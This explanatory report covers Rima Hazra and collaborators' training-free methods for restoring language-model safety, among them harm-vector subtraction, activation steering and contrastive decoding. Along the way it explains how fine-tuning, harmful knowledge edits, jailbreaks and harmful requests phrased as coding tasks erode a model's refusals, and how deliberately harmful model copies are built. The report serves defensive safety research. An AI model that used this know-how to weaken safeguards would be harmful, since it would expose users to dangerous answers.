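# Rima Hazra's research on lightweight, training-free safety fixes for language models

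## What safety problem does this research address, and who works on it?

Rima Hazra is a computer scientist at TCG CREST, a research institute in India, who works on stopping large language models from giving harmful answers. Since 2024, Hazra and co-authors, most of them at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kharagpur and the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), have published several methods that make a trained model safer without retraining it. These methods address the loss of safety that occurs when a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and someone else then adapts it for their own purpose. The adapted model refuses such requests less often than the original.

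### Basic terms

A language model stores what it has learned as weights, billions of numbers that stay fixed once training ends. The model breaks a user's question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which combines its input with its own weights. The intermediate results, called activations, differ for every question and last only until the answer is complete. A repair can change the weights, which alters the model permanently, or the activations, which alters the computation only while it runs.

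Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller set of examples, such as solved math problems, and usually changes a great many weights slightly. Model editing changes only a few weights, so that the model gives a new answer about one fact. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that names Google as the company Tim Cook runs. The edit replaces Google with Apple and should leave every other answer unchanged. Researchers usually check that the model gives the new answer, that it still does so when the question is reworded, and that unrelated answers stay the same. None of these checks involves a harmful request. But the model's tendency to refuse such requests depends on the same weights as everything else it has learned, so an edit can disturb that tendency just as fine-tuning can.

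Attack success rate is the share of harmful questions that get an unsafe answer, so lower is safer. In most of the tests below, the "attack" is the harmful question asked plainly. In its papers, the group uses GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to classify which answers are unsafe.

A model that refuses everything gives no unsafe answers, so the papers also report over-refusal, the share of harmless questions that a model refuses. They usually measure it on a set named XSTest. In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) found that the chat version of Llama-2-7B, a 2023 Meta model that the group usually tests, refused 17.8% of these questions. Mistral-7B refused only 5.2%, but it gave unsafe answers to 61% of the harmful instructions in a set named AdvBench, compared with 20% for Llama-2.

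### What an edit does to safety

The group's case that editing is risky begins with *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind* (Hazra, Layek and colleagues, 2024), which compared Llama-2-7B before and after a single edit. After an edit on a weapons topic, the rate of unsafe answers to other questions on that topic rose from 35.3% to 74.3%, while the rate on other topics rose only from 26.4% to 28.5%. After an edit on conspiracy theories, the rate on that topic rose from 19.5% to 67.3%. On milder subjects the rate often changed little, and on health and medicine it fell from 10.8% to 8.8%.

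These edits inserted harmful answers to harmful questions. The abstract's phrase "accurate information" obscures this, because the answers were accurate only in that they answered the question. The experiment shows that inserting one piece of harmful material can make a model less likely to refuse related questions, but not that a harmless correction, such as fixing the name of a chief executive, makes a model dangerous.

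The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the editing method. Averaged over six sensitive topics, the share of unsafe answers from Llama-2-7B roughly doubled, from 28% to 59%, when the researchers used ROME, an editing method that alters a single layer. With MEMIT, a related method, it rose to 35%. Mistral-7B's average rate rose slightly, from 30.0% to 32.8%. The average for Gemma-7B, a Google model, rose from 16.2% to 24.2%, although its rate on the weapons topic fell from 37.3% to 8.5%. Hazra and colleagues emphasize the share of answers that flipped from safe to unsafe, which was 13.5% for Mistral and 18.9% for Gemma. That figure leaves out answers that flipped from unsafe to safe.

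The results are also fairly noisy. On conspiracy theories, a topic with only 47 questions, the unedited Llama-2-7B has a rate of 19.5% in the ROME results and 33.3% in the MEMIT results. A ten-point change on one topic therefore means little, though a 48-point jump is hard to attribute to chance. Editing hardly changed the model's general knowledge. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was 46.86% before editing and between 46.6% and 46.9% in the edited versions the researchers tested, so checking only that score would not have revealed the damage.

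Harmless edits can also make a model less safe. For *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra and colleagues assembled NoIntentEdit, a set of roughly 40 harmless questions and answers, and again edited Llama-2-7B with one item at a time. Attack success rates rose by between one and seven points on all five sets of harmful questions. However, in *SafeInfer*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024) also measured Llama-2-7B before and after editing with ROME, and their edited model was safer than the original on three of six sets.

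| Harmful question set | NoIntentEdit edits: before → after | Edited model in SafeInfer: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 19.81% → 25.19% | 20.00% → 13.08% |
| DangerousQA | 8.50% → 13.50% | 12.50% → 8.00% |
| HEx-PHI | 42.42% → 43.64% | 49.09% → 24.45% |
| NicheHazardQA | 31.55% → 38.43% | 31.55% → 43.55% |
| HarmfulQA | 23.99% → 25.18% | not tested |
| TechHazardQA | not tested | 43.00% → 45.86% |
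| HarmEval | not tested | 12.73% → 18.18% |

The "before" columns describe the same unedited model, yet they differ by four points on DangerousQA and nearly seven on HEx-PHI. Part of the reason may be that Banerjee and colleagues sampled from the larger sets, while the *Safety Arithmetic* tests used the full sets. The difference is about as big as the entire effect of the harmless edits. The HEx-PHI rise in the middle column is four questions out of 330. The HarmEval result is also uncertain, because elsewhere *SafeInfer* reports a rate of 21.63% for the unedited model. Against that baseline, the edited model would be safer on HarmEval as well.

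NoIntentEdit's items come from topics such as hate speech, threats and racism, and its authors present it as a collection of edits that can compromise safety, so it is also not a random sample of everyday corrections. These experiments suggest that a single harmless edit on a sensitive topic may make unsafe answers slightly more common, but they cannot establish how often this happens.

Making more ordinary edits does more obvious harm, though much of it is to the model's abilities. Li and colleagues applied factual edits one after another and concluded that even a few dozen can weaken safety. They measured safety with TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods, and ToxiGen, which tests whether a model can classify toxic text, so neither test measures how often a model answers harmful requests. Yet many of the scores improved after 100 edits, which Li and colleagues attributed to a breakdown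 of the model's knowledge.

More recent work fits that explanation. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports the results of 1,000 successive edits on five pairings of model and editing method. Three of the five fell to around 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing. The edits still registered as 100% successful throughout these runs, so the usual editing checks would not have detected the damage.

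### What fine-tuning does to safety

The independent evidence is stronger for fine-tuning, including fine-tuning on harmless data. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a newer model from Alibaba, on 5,000 examples from Dolly, an ordinary set of instructions and answers. The model's safety score, assigned by a separate model, fell from about 5 to below 1.

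They also tracked where the weights went. The researchers trained one copy of the model on harmful answers and subtracted the original weights from the copy's, which gave them a "danger direction" *V*. At each step *t* of the harmless training they then computed the projection

⟨θₜ − θ₀, V / ‖V‖⟩,

where θ₀ is the original set of weights and θₜ the current one. This measures how far the model has drifted along *V*. The projection climbed steadily, while the corresponding projection on a "safety direction" stayed near zero. The decline in safety was uneven. As the drift grew from 0 to 6, the safety score slipped only from 5 to 4; the drift then slowed down, and the score collapsed. A developer who tested the model early in the run could easily have concluded that all was well.

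Adding *V* directly to the original weights also made the model less safe, which supports the idea that the direction matters. It's less clear that harmless training drifts along *V* for reasons related to danger. The researchers built the danger direction with supervised fine-tuning, the usual method of training on worked examples, and the safety direction with a technique that learns from preferences between answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly may overlap with the danger direction partly because both use the same training method.

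*DataShield* (2026) examines models' activations before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. Harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separable inside the fine-tuned models, but the models had become more likely to comply. This is encouraging for lightweight repairs, because the distinction they need is still there.

The loss is harder to measure than these results suggest. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) covers 150 fine-tuned checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from two base models and two datasets. Harmfulness scores differed between models trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds. They also differed when the same model was run at different temperatures, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. A before-and-after comparison of a single fine-tuned or edited model is subject to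 all of this uncertainty.

Many organizations download a model that somebody else has already fine-tuned, often without a full account of how. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) frames their choice as whether to deploy the model, block it or patch it, and proposes a patch that requires no training. Its main test group has nine models from the Llama-3.2-1B family and five from the Qwen3-1.7B family, and deliberately includes some whose makers had removed their refusals. Because of those models, the group's average safety loss would overstate the effect of harmless adaptation.

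### Who does the work

Hazra lists a doctorate at IIT Kharagpur from 2018 to 2023, after teaching posts at Indian colleges. According to TCG CREST's earlier *Rima Hazra* profile, the doctoral research covered information retrieval, language processing and graph learning, so safety came later. Hazra began a postdoc at SUTD in May 2023, took a remote visiting position at INSAIT, a Bulgarian institute, in February 2025, and had a spell as an independent researcher in April 2025.

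The positions after that are undated. The same TCG CREST profile lists Hazra as a research scientist and mentions a previous senior postdoctoral post at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands. TCG CREST's current *Rima Hazra* page lists Hazra as an assistant professor. Hazra's personal home page, whose latest entries are from December 2025, shows the National University of Singapore at the top but gives no start or end date, so its place in the sequence is uncertain.

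In this field, the first author usually does most of the work and the last author usually supervises it. Hazra is first author of *Sowing the Wind* and *Safety Arithmetic*, and Soujanya Poria of SUTD is last author of both. Somnath Banerjee of IIT Kharagpur is a middle author of those two papers. He is also first author of *SafeInfer* and *Soteria*, and Hazra is last author of both. *SafeInfer* intervenes while the model generates text, and *Soteria* adapts the approach to many languages. Sayan Layek, also of IIT Kharagpur, is second author of all four papers.

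Banerjee also led a series of related papers on harmful requests phrased as programming tasks, cultural harm, and how edits carry over between languages. Animesh Mukherjee, a computer science professor at IIT Kharagpur, was the last author on these papers, and Hazra was second to last. Several of these projects, along with *SafeInfer* and *Soteria*, make up Banerjee (2025), *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe*, a doctoral thesis that Mukherjee supervised and Banerjee defended in December 2025 while working at Cisco. Mukherjee (2025), in the talk *Safety Alignment of LLMs*, presented four of the projects as joint work by students and collaborators at Microsoft in India. One of the Microsoft collaborators, Shanu Kumar, is a co-author of *SafeInfer*. Banerjee led much of the work that this report groups under Hazra's name.

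In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra and colleagues thank a Microsoft Research program, AI Singapore and Singapore's education ministry for support. Hazra and Mukherjee also won a Microsoft academic grant in 2024, one of five awarded in India, which TCG CREST puts at about 1.5 million rupees. TCG CREST also lists a Google award of about $15,000, a Google Cloud grant of about $5,000, and a joint grant of about 10 million rupees from India's ANRF for work on attacks that exploit a model's reasoning. These sums are small for AI research, and they partly explain the interest in methods that avoid retraining.

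### The agenda for Global South languages

Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) make limited computing power an explicit theme of *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, a short February paper on where the group wants to go next. They argue that developers build and test safety measures mainly in English, and that these measures work less well in other languages. Attack success rose from about 9% for harmful requests in English to about 69% when the same requests mixed two languages in one sentence, an everyday habit called code-mixing.

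The paper's evidence comes from four of the group's own studies. Outside work supports the general concern. *IndicSafe* (2026) covers ten models in 12 Indic languages and reports that 18.7% of 60,000 answers were unsafe, and that the rate for one model, Qwen, was 49.5%. These rates are high, but they do not by themselves show that the models do worse in these languages than in English.

Banerjee and colleagues propose that researchers in the Global South test models in the languages and mixtures of languages that people around them use. Where a model fails, they favor small corrections over full retraining, such as adjusting the roughly 3% of weights most involved in harmful answers in a given language. They want local communities to help define what counts as harm by supplying the judgments that models learn from. And they want developers to check every safety patch and factual edit in less-resourced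 languages too, because edits made in English often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada.

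## How does Safety Arithmetic change a model's weights and activations?

*Safety Arithmetic*, which Hazra and colleagues presented at the EMNLP language-processing conference in November 2024, corrects both a model's weights and its activations. It subtracts from the weights a set of changes associated with harmful answers, then shifts the activations toward safe answers every time the model runs. The researchers tested it on general-purpose chat models, which they call base models, and on fine-tuned and edited models.

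### Subtracting a harm vector

The subtraction comes from task arithmetic, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They fine-tuned a model on a task and subtracted the original weights from the new ones to get a "task vector". Adding this vector to a model of the same design tends to make it better at the task, and subtracting it tends to make it worse.

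That makes it possible to reduce an unwanted behavior by first training a model to show more of it. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, on toxic online comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Applying a random vector of the same size had no effect, so the direction of the change mattered.

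Hazra and colleagues do the same with harmful answers. They make a harmful copy of the model by fine-tuning all its weights on questions and answers from NicheHazardQA, a set they also use for testing. If B stands for the original weights and H for the harmful copy's, the harm vector is

τ = H − B.

They then keep only the 10% of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. Calling the trimmed vector τ′ and the target model's weights T, the repaired weights are

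T′ = T − λτ′,

where λ is a scaling factor that the researchers set between 2 and 3.

Suppose a model had only five weights and the harm vector were (0.30, −0.02, 0.01, −0.25, 0.03). Keeping only the two entries with the largest absolute values leaves (0.30, 0, 0, −0.25, 0). If the target's weights are (1.0, 0.5, −0.2, 0.4, 0.1) and λ is 1, the repaired weights are (0.7, 0.5, −0.2, 0.65, 0.1). The fourth weight rises because harmful training had lowered it.

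With λ at 2 or 3, the target model's weights move two or three times as far as the harmful copy's did, in the opposite direction. If the target never had any harmful training, it ends up with weights that no training run has produced. The formula doesn't guarantee that the model keeps getting safer as its weights move farther, or that it stays competent, so the right λ has to be found by trial and error. Ilharco and colleagues chose theirs using held-out data.

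The trimming step comes from *TIES-Merging* by Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), a method for combining several fine-tuned models into one. They found that keeping only the largest 20% of each task vector's entries worked about as well as keeping all of them. Their full method also settles cases where one model's training raised a weight and another's lowered it. Safety Arithmetic has only one vector, so it needs only the trimming.

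For an edited model, Hazra and colleagues also limit the subtraction to the edited layer and its two neighbors. They multiply the trimmed vector by a mask that equals 1 in those layers and 0 elsewhere. If one layer of Llama-2-7B has been edited, the subtraction changes only three of the model's 32 layers.

The closest precedent is RESTA, which Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) introduced in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* a few months earlier. Poria is the last author of both papers. RESTA adds a "safety vector" to a fine-tuned model. This vector is the original weights minus those of a harmful copy, or B − H. It is the harm vector with its sign reversed, so adding it is the same as subtracting the harm vector.

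RESTA differs from Safety Arithmetic mainly in how strongly it applies the safety vector and in what it discards. It uses the whole vector at half strength, while Safety Arithmetic uses a tenth of the entries at two to three times full strength. RESTA can also thin out the changes that ordinary fine-tuning made to the target model, so that they interfere less with the safety vector. It does this by setting a random 30% of the changes to zero and enlarging the rest to compensate. This step cut unsafe answers by about one further percentage point when the fine-tuning had trained a small add-on to the model, but did not help when it had changed all the weights.

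In the RESTA team's own tests on Llama-2, the method cut the average share of unsafe answers across three existing sets of harmful questions from 18.6% to 5.1% for models with the small add-on and from 9.2% to 1.5% for fully fine-tuned ones. The idea of repairing a model with the weights of a harmful copy had therefore already been published, with good results, when *Safety Arithmetic* appeared. Hazra and colleagues added the trimming of the harm vector, the mask for edited models and the combination with steering.

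### Steering the activations

The steering step uses in-context vectors, a technique from Liu and colleagues. As *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024) describes it, the technique takes pairs of good and bad examples, records the model's activations on each, and finds the main direction in which the activations differ. Hazra and colleagues use about 30 harmful questions, each with a safe and an unsafe answer.

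For pair *i*, let sᵢ be the activations for the safe answer, joined across all layers into one long list, and uᵢ the same for the unsafe answer. The in-context vector is the list *v* of length 1 that maximizes

(1/N) Σᵢ (v·sᵢ − v·uᵢ)²,

where N is the number of pairs. The formula looks for the direction along which safe and unsafe answers lie furthest apart.

Because of the square, *v* and −*v* get the same score, and one of them points toward unsafe answers. The implementer has to choose the right one, for example by checking that v·sᵢ is larger than v·uᵢ on average and reversing *v* if it isn't. Squaring also hides disagreement between pairs. If two pairs had differences of (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the direction (1, 0) would score highly even though the average difference is zero. A plain average of the differences avoids both problems. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*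 (2024), by Arditi and colleagues, uses a difference of averages to find a direction that, when added to models' activations, makes them refuse even harmless requests.

Once the vector is ready, the method cuts it back into one piece per layer. At every layer and every token, it adds that layer's piece, vₗ, to the activation *a*:

a′ = a + αvₗ.

The strength α is 0.12. The method then multiplies a′ by ‖a‖/‖a′‖ to restore the activation's original length. Without this step, the additions could build up over dozens of layers and push activations outside the range later layers normally receive.

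If an activation is (3, 4), which has length 5, and αvₗ is (0.5, 0), adding them gives (3.5, 4), which has length of about 5.32. Scaling that back to length 5 gives about (3.29, 3.76). The second number falls, even though the steering vector has a zero there, because scaling shrinks both numbers to restore the original length. Only the activation's direction changes, by about four degrees.

The subtraction happens once and adds no computation when the model runs. Steering has to be applied whenever the model is in use, so a developer needs software that can modify activations at every layer. Anyone who copies only the repaired weights loses the protection from steering.

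### How much each step contributes

Hazra and colleagues tested the steps separately and together. These are the attack success rates on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions. WizardMath and LlamaMath are versions of Llama-2 that others had fine-tuned for mathematics.

| Model | Original | Full harm vector | Trimmed harm vector | Steering alone | Trimmed vector and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
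| Llama-2-7B | 19.81% | 21.73% | 12.88% | 14.62% | 6.15% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.96% | 63.08% | 39.81% | 44.23% | 24.23% |
| WizardMath-7B | 79.62% | 50.77% | 51.35% | 79.62% | 37.69% |
| LlamaMath | 56.73% | 35.96% | 20.00% | 49.81% | 15.58% |

The combination is the best option in every row. For Llama-2 it reduces the number of unsafe answers from 103 to 32.

Trimming makes a big difference to the base models. Subtracting the full vector left Llama-2 and Mistral slightly less safe than before, while subtracting the trimmed vector cut their rates of unsafe responses by about a third. This is possibly because the small entries are mostly unrelated to harm, so subtracting millions of them disturbs the model without making it safer. But trimming made almost no difference to WizardMath, and RESTA worked on fine-tuned models without trimming its safety vector. Trimming may matter most when a model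 still has most of its original safety training, since there is more to disturb.

Steering alone did not lower WizardMath's rate, but after the trimmed subtraction it lowered the rate by a further 14 points. For Llama-2 and Mistral, the combined effect of the two steps is about the sum of their separate effects. WizardMath may have shifted so far toward answering everything that a small change to its activations can't make it refuse until its weights have changed. If so, steering alone is a poor choice for the models that most need repair.

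The rate also fell on HEx-PHI, from 42.42% to 11.82% for Llama-2 and from 54.55% to 35.15% for Mistral. On DangerousQA, it fell from 8.5% to 4.5% for Llama-2, a difference of only eight questions out of 200.

For Llama-2 after a harmless edit, the combination reduced the AdvBench rate from 25.19% to 5.96%. The edit had raised the rate by about five points, so the method did far more than undo the edit's damage. The repaired edited model is almost exactly as safe as the repaired unedited one. This suggests that the method makes the model more cautious in general, but it is little evidence of whether the three-layer mask finds and reverses what the edit changed.

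After treatment, LlamaMath was slightly safer than the original Llama-2, but WizardMath still answered 37.69% of the harmful instructions, almost twice Llama-2's rate. A third fine-tuned model, trained to write code, answered 51.54%, down from about 92%. Safety Arithmetic made WizardMath and the code model considerably safer, but both still often complied with plainly worded harmful requests.

The absolute rates also require caution because they differ widely between papers. In the RESTA paper, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the same untouched chat version of Llama-2-7B on 200 AdvBench items and found 1.51% of its answers unsafe, compared with 19.81% in *Safety Arithmetic*. On HarmfulQA, the rates were 1.53% and 23.99%. Both papers used GPT-4 as the judge. Sampling can't explain gaps this large, so the two teams must have prompted the model or judged its answers differently. The unsafe rates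 RESTA reports for Llama-2 before any repair are lower than those *Safety Arithmetic* reports after repair. Rates can still be compared within each paper, but not between the two papers to judge which method works better.

### What the repair costs

Safety Arithmetic lowered some of the models' general-ability scores, so Hazra and colleagues' caption is wrong to describe no degradation. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama-2 lost 1.3 points and Mistral lost 1.9. The exam has about 14,000 questions, so drops of this size are unlikely to be chance. They are small compared with the gain in safety, and many developers would accept them.

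A later outside test of RESTA found much larger losses. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two newer models to sort news stories and online questions by topic, then used RESTA to try to restore their safety. RESTA worked well on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. For the news task, it raised the share of AdvBench requests the model refused from 9% to 99% with no loss of accuracy. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused only 51%, and its accuracy fell from 86% to 69%. For the online questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 63% to 25%.

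Zhou and colleagues argue that the safety vector combines a change in safety with other changes that suppress general ability. Training a model on a few hundred harmful answers teaches it other things besides harmfulness, and the subtraction carries all of them over. Their method keeps only the part of the vector that lies along directions the model uses when it refuses harmful requests. With that filter, Llama-3.1 refused every AdvBench request after the news training and lost only one point of accuracy.

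They were testing a rival to their own method, and scaling down the safety vector might have harmed Llama less. Still, the result is directly relevant to Safety Arithmetic, which subtracts the same kind of vector. Safety Arithmetic trims the vector according to the size of its entries, but a large change to a weight may have nothing to do with safety. The small MMLU losses on Llama-2 and Mistral are therefore weak evidence that losses would be small on other models.

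Safety Arithmetic reduced over-refusal in Llama-2, which refused 17.8% of the harmless XSTest questions before treatment and 8.7% after it, even though it also gave far fewer unsafe answers. This is somewhat surprising, because pushing a model toward refusal usually makes it refuse more harmless questions too. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 11 kinds of refusal have distinct directions in the activations, but that steering along any of them leads to much the same trade-off with over-refusal. Safety Arithmetic may avoid this trade-off because its vector comes from safe and unsafe answers to the same harmful questions, so it need not encode how dangerous a question sounds. The experiments don't test that explanation.

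### What "training-free" covers

Hazra and colleagues call the method training-free because it doesn't train the target model. It does require training the harmful copy, which *Safety Arithmetic* does with full fine-tuning, the kind that takes the most compute. This deliberately produces a dangerous model, which the developer then has to store securely or delete.

In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) don't count ordinary task vectors as training-free, because they require fine-tuning. They propose a replacement that needs only the activations a model produces while reading and writing text. They collect answers that show a trait and answers that don't, then take the difference between the two groups' average activations. They convert this difference, called a steering vector, into a permanent change to a layer's weights, designed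 so that a typical input shifts the layer's output along the vector.

Subtracting that change worked better than subtracting an ordinary task vector in tests on Llama-3.1-8B. In a setting where the model scored 95 out of 100 for "evil" answers, the new method reduced the score to 0.5, while the ordinary task vector reduced it to 8.6. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the score fell from 92 to 15 with the new method and to 32 with the task vector. MMLU scores barely changed. The results show that a weight repair can work without a second trained model. But the tests concern a model's manner and honesty, so they don't show that the method would stop a model from answering harmful requests.

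The case for avoiding training also depends on how much retraining the alternative requires. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes its own repair method, lists brief retraining on safety examples alongside RESTA among the current ways to repair a fine-tuned model. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), 10 safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate to zero in models that had lost their refusals after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. For models fine-tuned on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. RESTA's harmful copy needed 100 examples and the one in *LSSF* needed 500, so building the vector can take more training data than retraining the target model.

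The vector's advantage is that it can be reused. Bhardwaj and colleagues computed one safety vector for each style of fine-tuning and applied it unchanged to five models, trained on Chinese, Hindi, English, code and mathematics. An organization that maintains dozens of variants of one base model could make a single harmful copy and use it to repair all of them by subtraction, though it would still have to test each one. The benefit is much less clear for someone with only one model to fix.

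## How do the later methods change the recipe?

Safety Arithmetic subtracts a harm vector from a model's weights and then steers every layer. The group's other methods keep some of these parts and apply them more selectively. SafeInfer steers a single layer and also corrects each token choice. Soteria subtracts the harm vector from a small share of the weights, chosen separately for each language. SafeMath drops the subtraction and steers with two vectors at once. ProSocialAlign and AURA add a trained model that scores possible answers.

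### SafeInfer

SafeInfer's steering vector builds on research into attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that move information between tokens. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found that when a model works out a task from examples in its prompt, a few heads carry a compact representation of the task. They called this representation a function vector, and inserting it made the model perform the task even without examples in the prompt.

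Banerjee and colleagues treat answering harmful questions safely as one such task. They write about 100 prompts, each with ten harmful questions and safe answers followed by one more question. They average each selected head's output over these prompts and add the averages together to get a safety vector, SV. While the model runs, they add it to the activation *h* at the ninth layer:

h′ = h + γSV,

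with γ set to 0.5. Unlike Safety Arithmetic's in-context vector, SV doesn't come from comparing safe answers with unsafe ones, so it may also encode whatever else the prompts have in common, such as their question-and-answer format. The researchers also chose the heads for their importance on ordinary tasks, which need not be the heads that matter most for refusing.

The other half of SafeInfer acts during decoding, the step at which a model picks its next token from a list of probabilities. It requires a harmful copy of the model, which Banerjee and colleagues fine-tune on about 100 harmful questions and answers. Suppose the steered target model gives token *x* the probability p(x) and the harmful copy gives it q(x). SafeInfer takes the larger of the two for every token and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

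c(x) = max(p(x), q(x)) / Σᵧ max(p(y), q(y)).

This "union" comes from Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*. The token's final score is

p(x) − λc(x),

where λ is 0.99. Here is an invented example with only three possible first tokens.

| Token | Target, p | Harmful copy, q | Larger of the two | Union, c | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
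| Sorry | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.073 |
| Sure | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 | −0.104 |
| The | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.042 |

The target model would most likely have begun with "Sure". After the correction, "Sorry" has the highest score and "Sure" the lowest. "Sorry" and "The" shrink by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. The union has an advantage over subtracting the harmful copy's probabilities, which would almost cancel "The" even though both models give it nearly the same probability. When the two models give every token the same probability, as they might on a harmless question, the ranking doesn't change.

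The example uses the formula printed in the *SafeInfer* paper, which subtracts one set of probabilities from another. The resulting scores can be negative, so sampling tokens at random requires another rule to turn them back into probabilities. Subtracting their logarithms would give different scores, but "Sure" would still rank last.

Banerjee and colleagues tested the two stages separately and together on Llama-2-7B, along with two rival decoding methods. SafeDecoding raises the probability of tokens that begin a safety warning, which often rank fairly high even when the model is about to comply. Self-CD compares the model's probabilities with and without a safety instruction in the prompt, so it needs no second model. These are the attack success rates.

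| Question set | Original | Vector alone | Decoding alone | Both (SafeInfer) | SafeDecoding | Self-CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 20.00% | 14.62% | 1.92% | 2.69% | 4.92% | 3.30% |
| DangerousQA | 12.50% | 4.00% | 5.50% | 3.00% | 5.00% | 5.50% |
| HEx-PHI | 49.09% | 23.64% | 5.45% | 3.64% | 6.36% | 4.20% |
| NicheHazardQA | 31.55% | 19.92% | 2.34% | 1.94% | 2.77% | 8.79% |
| TechHazardQA | 43.00% | 45.57% | 8.85% | 6.14% | 9.10% | 20.00% |
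| HarmEval | 21.63% | 14.55% | 1.82% | 1.09% | 6.00% | 9.45% |

Most of the safety gain comes from decoding. On AdvBench, decoding alone does slightly better than decoding with the vector, but only by a few questions. DangerousQA is the only set on which the vector alone beats decoding alone. On a version of Llama-2 with one edited fact, the vector alone made the model less safe on four of the six sets.

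The vector helps more when the questions are harder to refuse. When Banerjee and colleagues phrased the TechHazardQA questions as programming tasks, Llama-2 gave unsafe answers to 86.85% of them. Decoding alone reduced this to 28.28%, and adding the vector reduced it to 16.57%, even though the vector by itself had no benefit. On AdvBench, five published jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat refusals, succeeded between 29% and 52% of the time against the original Llama-2 and at most 7% of the time against Llama-2 with SafeInfer.

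SafeInfer was much less effective on Mistral-7B. The rate of unsafe answers fell from 65.00% to 21.54% on AdvBench and from 72.42% to 48.28% on TechHazardQA, possibly because Mistral complies readily even without harmful training. The formula penalizes a token only if the harmful copy favors it more than the target does, so it has less to penalize when the target is already compliant.

The treated Llama-2 refused 20.09% of the harmless XSTest questions, compared with 17.83% before treatment and 80.30% under SafeDecoding. Mistral's rate didn't change. The comparison with SafeDecoding needs rechecking because the paper describes its measure backwards, with "full compliance" counted as refusal. If the researchers recorded SafeDecoding's figure that way, its true refusal rate would also be about 20%. General ability barely changed, with MMLU scores falling by less than half a point on both models.

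SafeInfer's main drawback is that, unlike Safety Arithmetic, it has to run its harmful copy alongside the target model for every token. This roughly doubles the computation and keeps a deliberately dangerous model in service. Banerjee and colleagues recover some of the speed with speculative sampling, which drafts several tokens quickly and then checks them together. Self-CD avoids the dangerous copy and came within about a point of SafeInfer on AdvBench and HEx-PHI, so the extra model may not be worth having for every use.

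### Soteria

In *Soteria*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) return to subtracting a harm vector from the weights, but only in the attention heads that matter for a particular language. They find these heads with five ordinary tasks translated into that language: naming antonyms, capitals and currencies; sorting news stories; and judging whether a film review is positive.

The procedure starts with prompts that contain correct examples, such as "awake" paired with "asleep" and "up" with "down". The researchers record each head's average output on these prompts. They then shuffle the answers, so that "awake" might go with "down", which makes it harder for the model to work out the task. Finally, they run the shuffled prompt again with one head's output replaced by its average from the correct prompts. The head's effect is

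P(correct answer, with the head replaced) − P(correct answer, without the replacement).

A head that raises the probability of the right answer carries information about the task. The researchers measure this effect for every head and language, average it over the tasks and keep the highest-ranking heads.

Each head has a block of output weights, which turns the head's result into a form the rest of the model can use. Soteria subtracts the harm vector from these blocks in the chosen heads and leaves all other weights unchanged. The harmful copy is again the only model that needs training, and nothing has to run alongside the target afterwards. Adding a language requires translations of ordinary tasks, which are easier to obtain than harmful questions and answers in that language.

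Banerjee and colleagues say that Soteria changes about 3% of the model's weights. A model with 8 billion weights has roughly 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads, and Soteria uses half of them. Each output block has 128 × 4,096 weights, so the total is

512 × 128 × 4,096 ≈ 268 million,

or 3.4% of 8 billion. The small percentage comes mostly from leaving the other kinds of weights alone. Half of all heads is not a very selective choice, but attack success was noticeably higher when the researchers used only a quarter of them. Using more than half brought little further benefit.

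The abstract describes the chosen heads as those "most responsible for harmful content generation", but the selection procedure doesn't measure that, because none of its tasks involves harm. Still, the choice of heads seems to matter. In a control experiment in the doctoral thesis, Banerjee applied the subtraction to randomly chosen heads in Llama 3.1. On MultiJail, a set of harmful questions in several languages, the average attack success rate in high-resource languages (those with plenty of training text) fell from 42% to 32% with random heads and to 19% with selected ones. So a good part of the benefit comes from subtracting the harm vector almost anywhere in the output weights, and selecting the heads roughly doubles that benefit.

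Selecting by head also seems to work better than selecting by size. One comparison method subtracted the largest 3% of the harm vector's entries across the whole model. On the same languages and model, it left attack success at 30–35%, compared with 25–30% for Safety Arithmetic and 15–20% for Soteria.

Soteria is less effective in languages with less training text. On XSafety, another multilingual set, the average rate for Llama 3.1 fell from 11.0% to 3.8% across five high-resource languages, including English and Chinese. It fell from 12.3% to 6.0% in Arabic, Bulgarian, Hindi and Thai, and from 12.3% to 7.7% in the three low-resource languages, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. The relative reduction was about two-thirds in the high-resource languages and just over a third in the low-resource ones.

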